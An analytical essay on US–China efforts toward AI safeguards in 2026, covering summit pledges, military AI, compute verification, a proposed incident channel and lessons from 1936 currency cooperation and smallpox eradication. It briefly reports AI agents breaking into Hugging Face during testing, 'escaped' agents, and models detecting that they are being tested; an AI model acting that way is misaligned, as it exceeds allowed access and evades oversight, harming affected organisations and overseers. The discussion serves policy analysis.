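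After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that they both thought it was good to have at least minimal AI safeguards. When a reporter asked what that would mean, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, said that all three leaders broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats.

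Back in Washington the next day, Trump went further, announcing that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, called this new for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. It found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Since the leaders had not discussed definitions on Thursday, the agreement Trump announced on Friday can hardly have been more than an agreement to talk.

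The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It records Xi's call for coordination and human control, and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI alone. Beijing may have left the guardrails out because there was nothing definite to report. It had little reason to hide them, since Xi had asked for safeguards in September.

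The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in his speech of 10 November has a somewhat firmer basis. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) notes that the Treasury released the speech, so the expectation is at least in an official American document, but the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not repeat it. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as also wanting to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

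| Commitment | Who announced it | Where it is written down |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Both governments' accounts |
| AI stays under human control | Xi | Chinese account |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent | American speech, as an expectation |
| Joint guardrails | Trump | No published text |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (2026) | Bessent | No published text |

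The exchange would not bind developers, but it could help the two governments agree on a rule later, because they cannot set a common pass mark until they measure the same thing. Suppose each side tests whether a model can break into a bank's network. If American testers give the model a week and a set of hacking tools, and Chinese testers give it an hour and no tools, the same model may fail in the United States and pass in China. Comparing methods would show both governments that their tests differ.

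But both sides will limit what they share. Testers find dangerous abilities by getting a model to use them, and an attacker could use the same techniques on a published model. The two sides could more safely discuss how long to test, how to tell when a model has detected that it is being tested, and who should check the results.

### The military pledge and its precedent

The source for the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is what Bessent told the American business channel CNBC on 20 November. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the pledge. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

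Bessent's wording also changed as he spoke. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a drone picked its own target during a battle that a general had already ordered, the first version would require a person to approve the target, but the second would not, because a person had launched the operation.

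Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so that they would be involved in every decision but control few of them. He thought researchers should first work out concrete cases in which an AI error could start or prolong a war, which nobody has yet done adequately.

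The precedent is a statement from November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders also called for care in developing military AI. Both governments included the commitment on nuclear weapons in their written accounts of the meeting. It had no means of verification, but it was clear because it covered one decision that both militaries already reserve for people. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022.

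The 2026 pledge would cover much more, so it would be more useful if it is real, but it is also harder to define. Nuclear weapons were an easy place to start because neither government wanted a machine to launch them, so neither gave anything up. Limits on drones and air defences are harder to accept because a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Neither pledge applies to the companies that build frontier systems, so an American company could still test its agents as carelessly as before even if Trump and Xi kept their promise fully.

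### Why restraint is harder to supply than information

Publishing a report or sending a warning leaves a country's position in AI roughly unchanged, but a limit on development can change who is ahead, and different limits favour different sides.

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, and both governments ban anything more capable than the best American model for a year. The American company must stop at once, while the Chinese company can continue for six months until it catches up. The American lead would be gone before the rule restricted the Chinese company at all. The governments could instead order both companies to stop where they are. That would preserve the American lead, but the Chinese company would have to stay below a level its rival had already reached, and Beijing would call that another attempt to hold China down. If both companies instead worked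 at half speed, the Chinese company would need twelve months rather than six to reach the present American level. A ceiling on dangerous capability is the simplest of these rules to justify, and it restricts the leader first.

American officials speak as if staying ahead of China in AI matters more to them than agreeing on common safety rules. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported the Treasury secretary's view in June. A month earlier, Bessent had said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he describes putting American practices and values into the safeguards and then rolling them out to the world. This approach offers China common rules, but Washington would write them. Beijing would be more likely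 to accept a rule it had helped draft.

It is also hard for each country to tell whether the other is exercising restraint. If a company skips a safety test, the other country won't find out unless something goes wrong. A failure to share a warning is easier to detect, because a country whose hospital has been hacked will eventually learn that it wasn't warned.

Very large training projects are the exception. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second when training a model, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone monitoring electricity use. With 750 chips, about the number at which the November export rule applies, the same project would take more than ten years. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on training without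 seeing the model. They would need access to the data centres, though. Trump has said he will not let American companies build them abroad, and if he keeps to that, the training Beijing most wants to check will happen in the United States.

Counting chips does little to check whether companies follow safety rules after training. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and models can cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. To enforce a rule on how carefully companies test their models, inspectors would need to read developers' logs. China refuses that kind of access, and American companies would dislike it too.

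A third developer can also undercut an agreement between the first two. If the nearest outsider is nine months behind, the leaders can pause completely for only nine months before a developer with no obligations overtakes them. The Stanford count suggests that Britain, for one, poses little threat of this kind. The developer most likely to undercut an American company is another American company or a Chinese one, and the American and Chinese governments could bind both, so a two-country rule is more practical than it first appears. Open-weight models weaken this argument, because an outsider that starts from a published Chinese model may be much less than nine months behind.

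The first two countries would therefore have to keep persuading others to join, and each would have to believe that the other will still comply when a newcomer starts to catch up.

### Calls to slow down together

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development at the frontier, though their companies would bear the cost. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

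A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and rivals that agree among themselves to hold back products may break American competition law. A government can solve both problems by applying the same limit to every company in its country. It cannot apply that limit to companies in the other country, which is why calls for common safety rules involve both the American and Chinese governments.

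Some people in the industry have changed their tone. Alexandr Wang, who took out the "AI War" advertisement and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November saying that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. He urged researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA quotes her as saying that this could not wait until 2027. Congress could impose such a pause on American companies, but if China did not follow, it would last only as long as Americans were willing to lose their lead.

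Beijing answered on 14 September. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", and called for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. He seems to have been answering Amodei's other argument, that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. An appeal for both countries to slow down is unlikely to persuade Beijing if it comes with an argument that China must stay behind.

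Chinese officials may be moving towards their own limits on AI models. Delo reports that the government sent representatives of the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Restricting release would protect other countries from a dangerous open-weight model but would not slow the training of the next one.

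Trump first responded that month by refusing new guardrails, and the voluntary accord followed within days. The accord covers how companies check their systems and leaves the pace to them. In November Trump promised joint guardrails, the closest either president has come to accepting what the company leaders asked for. He was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had opposed unlimited building of data centres in the midterm elections. If the outages continue, he has a domestic reason to follow through on the promise.

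Frontier AI developers have never had common safety rules, so neither country has withdrawn them. Each government can fairly be blamed, however, for having so little to offer the other. An effective national duty to test models and report accidents would protect a country's own citizens even if the other country did nothing, and only such a duty would make a promise of joint guardrails believable.

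## Signs that the gap is closing or widening

A president can easily promise "joint guardrails", so such a promise is poor evidence that anybody will supply them. Better evidence would be an event that observers can date or count and that would be unexpected under one of the rival views. Two earlier cases suggest what to look for. In 1936 three governments closed part of the monetary gap that Kindleberger described, and in the 1960s and 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox during the cold war.

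### The repair of 1936

By the summer of 1936 France was one of the last large countries on the gold standard, and it was losing gold fast. Léon Blum's new government needed to devalue the franc but feared that Britain and the United States would devalue in response. On the night of 25 September the three governments began publishing separate but nearly identical statements. They accepted the French devaluation and promised to avoid disturbing one another's currencies. They signed no treaty, but historians call the result the Tripartite Agreement.

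The statements alone would have proved little, but less than three weeks later the three treasuries added a working arrangement. Each country had a fund for buying and selling currencies, and each now let the others' funds exchange its currency for gold. If the British fund bought dollars to steady the exchange rate, it could exchange them for gold almost at once instead of holding a currency that might lose value. Any of the three could change its terms at 24 hours' notice.

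The burden on each country was small, because each fund carried the risk for only about a day. Britain and the United States had already devalued, so they could easily accept France doing the same. All three also wanted to avoid another round of devaluations while Germany was rearming. Later events are evidence that they supplied the public good: London and Washington did not retaliate, the funds settled their balances in gold, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined that November. The arrangement survived two further falls in the franc, in 1937 and 1938, and lasted until the war.

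It helped steady exchange rates, one of the five jobs on Kindleberger's list, but it came five years after the panic of 1931 and provided no emergency loans.

The White House announced the AI incident channel on 25 September 2026, ninety years to the day after the Tripartite Agreement on currencies. Both times the governments published parallel texts. A working arrangement followed within three weeks in 1936, but not in 2026. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

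### Smallpox and the cold war

The Soviet Union walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1949 and returned in the late 1950s. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the organisation eradicate smallpox, and the member states adopted the goal a year later. They gave it very little money, and the campaign progressed slowly for several years. It became a serious worldwide effort only in 1967, after they narrowly approved a regular budget of about $2.4 million a year. The 1959 resolution therefore did not show that states were supplying the public good, which took another eight years.

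The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for a campaign in some twenty countries of west and central Africa. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva. The countries that still had the disease covered about two-thirds of the total cost of roughly $300 million, mostly by paying their own health workers.

Neither superpower gained anything from smallpox in the other's territory, and both were paying to vaccinate their own people against imported cases. The disease was also unusually easy to monitor. It had no animal host, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so a government could not hide an outbreak for long. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested donated vaccine, so nobody had to rely on a donor's claims about its quality.

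The WHO required at least two years without a smallpox case, together with active searches, as proof of success. International commissions then visited the countries to check the records and look for missed cases. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a new case that doctors could confirm, and in 1980 it declared the disease eradicated.

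The programme survived the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, but it did not make the two rivals trustworthy in related matters. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the Soviet military produced large quantities of smallpox for use as a weapon. An AI incident channel between the United States and China could likewise work well while either country secretly built systems the other would consider dangerous.

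### Five tests of real supply

*Money* is the easiest test to apply, and the eight years lost on smallpox show why it matters. The sums needed for AI can be small. An incident desk with one engineer and one interpreter always on duty would need about ten people in each capital, because it takes about five people working 40-hour weeks to cover one post around the clock. If a government promises a channel but has not funded those ten jobs within a year, it probably does not want the channel very much.

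Those people also need to be named staff, or at least belong to a named office. Henderson's unit in Geneva had a staff and an address, so a health ministry with a suspected case knew whom to tell. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can reach a political decision faster by direct contact, but that contact may end when either leaves his post.

*Use under strain* is harder to observe, because a silent channel may mean that nothing has happened or that nobody is reporting. Test calls help distinguish the two if there are enough of them. Suppose an office fails to answer one call in five. It would still answer all four quarterly tests in a year about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the office is reliable. It would answer all twelve monthly tests only about 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹²). Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour.

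Observers can tell whether a channel survives a political quarrel only if it is already running when the quarrel begins. The monetary arrangement of 1936 was already running when the franc fell again, and it survived. If a dispute merely delays the start of the AI channel, observers will learn that it was fragile but not whether it would have been reliable once engineers had worked together for a year.

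*Benefit to third countries* separates a global public good from a service that two powers provide for each other. The smallpox programme protected every country, including those that had contributed nothing. The 1936 arrangement did less, but three smaller countries could join it. Washington and Beijing could pass this test without opening the AI channel to everyone, for example by sending other governments a redacted description of an escaped agent's traffic. They could also publish the number of warnings sent each year, so that others know whether the channel is in use.

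### What to watch for

The deadlines in the table below are judgements, but the one for the incident channel can be compared with the timeline of the US–China Board of Trade. Trump and Xi agreed to create the board in May 2026, and it began operating in late September, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). The board first met on 13 November, by video, and its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. At the same pace, the incident channel would start in late January 2027. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) called farm trade relatively straightforward compared with AI, so a somewhat later start would not be alarming.

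A staffed desk can acknowledge a message within an hour, even if its staff understand nothing about the incident yet. A useful description of the incident should follow within a day.

| Good | Sign of escape | Sign of failure | Looks like progress but is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | By the end of 2027, a published assessment includes outside tests of at least one unreleased American model and one unreleased Chinese model | Neither international group publishes a full report in 2027 | A summit declaration praises science but offers no money or access to models |
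| Incident coordination | Both governments name an office by 31 March 2027, answer twelve monthly test calls in a row, and acknowledge the first real warning within an hour | No office has a name by 25 September 2027, or a real warning goes unanswered for 24 hours | Another round of talks ends with a promise to speed up work on the channel |
| Common safety rules | By the end of 2027, both countries legally require developers to report an escaped agent, with the same trigger and deadline, and each has enforced the duty at least once | At the end of 2027, at least one country still has no national duty that covers agents in testing | The presidents repeat the words "joint guardrails" without publishing a text |

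Some of these events would happen in private. A company might let British testers examine an unreleased model on condition that they publish nothing, or Beijing might acknowledge a warning without announcing it. The two governments would be safer, but other countries could not rely on help they did not know about. The table therefore includes only what the suppliers make public, so it may understate bilateral cooperation.

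The White House gave a small example of an incomplete assessment on 3 December, when its AI task force met the six companies that had signed the September accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the two sides repeated the government's judgement that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and hospitals everywhere depend on encryption, so the judgement matters outside the United States, but foreign experts would need the supporting evidence before their governments could rely on it.

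### How the signs separate the views

An event helps to show whether neglect or rivalry is the main reason for the gap if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose an observer gives the two explanations equal odds. She thinks a serious trade dispute would lead one side to suspend a working channel 40 per cent of the time if rivalry is the main reason, but only 10 per cent if neglect is. A suspension would then raise her estimate for rivalry from 50 to 80 per cent, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the channel survived the dispute, her estimate would fall to 40 per cent. A friendly phrase at a summit is about equally likely under either explanation, so it should not change her estimate.

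A suspension of the AI dialogue would not necessarily be a sign of rivalry, though. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. If those collapse, an AI meeting may be cancelled only because the officials who run both are busy with tariffs. Stronger evidence of rivalry would be one government telling its technical staff to stop answering test calls, or ignoring a real warning in order to put pressure on the other.

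The case for a Kindleberger trap would be stronger if the two powers declined to supply something that both wanted and that gave neither an advantage. The incident desk is a good candidate, because both governments have asked for the channel and can afford its ten salaries. Global Times reports that the two militaries' maritime safety group met in May and again in November, and that it has already agreed on topics for 2027. If those meetings and the farm talks continue until September 2027 while nobody staffs the AI desk, general hostility will be a poor explanation for the vacancy. Disagreement over what counts as an incident would be a better one, but only for a while, since the two sides could begin with cases that nobody disputes, such as an agent inside a hospital's network.

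If countries other than the United States and China supplied the missing part of the public good, that would support the view that no leader is needed. Another well-written summary of published research would add little support. The evidence would be much stronger if institutes in Britain, Japan and Singapore obtained access to unreleased models and published what they found, or if a group of middle-sized countries opened a shared warning centre that developers actually used. The view would lose support if such a group offered the money and staff but every developer turned it away.

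Evidence could also strengthen or weaken the two governments' claims. Washington's claim that supervision at home protects everybody would look stronger if outside auditors found dangerous faults in American models and the companies fixed them before anyone was hurt. It would look weaker if American test agents harmed more victims abroad. Beijing's claim would look stronger if several WAICO members paid into its budget, or if WAICO issued its first safety warning to them, but more training places would not be evidence about frontier risk.

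### Dates already set

The AI exchange that UDN reported for 27 November was the first of these tests. The useful result would be a text, published by either government, that names an office or defines an incident.

G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at the Trump National Doral resort in Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). VOA expects Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. The agenda favours growth over safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the United States has reduced sixteen working groups to four tracks, and AI innovation is one of three main subjects, along with deregulation and energy.

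Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* reports, citing Reuters, that Washington has also left out the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. Georgieva, who warned about AI's risks in October, had attended every G20 leaders' summit since she took over the IMF in 2019. Her exclusion fits the extended version of the trap, but it is evidence about finance rather than AI governance, and the administration objected to the institutions' priorities, including their work on climate change.

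Delegations from 34 countries are expected in Miami, so it would be a convenient place to announce that the United States and China will pass some AI warnings on to other countries. A written commitment, even a short one, would matter more than a long conversation between the presidents, especially if it named the office responsible and a date for the first test call.

The two sides are negotiating an extension of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, but they have made the task harder. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent for China. Beijing replied the next day that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's latest suspension of its minerals ban roughly matches the length of the truce. The suspension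 ends on 27 January, so Beijing could let it lapse soon after a failure to renew the truce.

Trade disputes have not stopped all contact so far. On 19 November, the Chinese commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" the new American restrictions, but in the same briefing it promised an early meeting of the farm group, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. That meeting then took place. If the truce lapses and only the AI talks stop, that will suggest rivalry over AI in particular. If every economic working group stops at once, the AI talks may have stopped because they were grouped with the economic talks.

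By 31 December, each of the American companies should form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. By 31 January, minimum standards for these controls should be in place, and a board committee at each company should have met to review compliance. The standards may be only a few days old when the committee meets, so its review may show little about whether they work. The first audit that finds a serious fault, and the company's response to it, will be more informative than the number of companies that name an auditor.

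The UN panel's next annual report, due by May 2027, should show whether China has joined the panel's donors.
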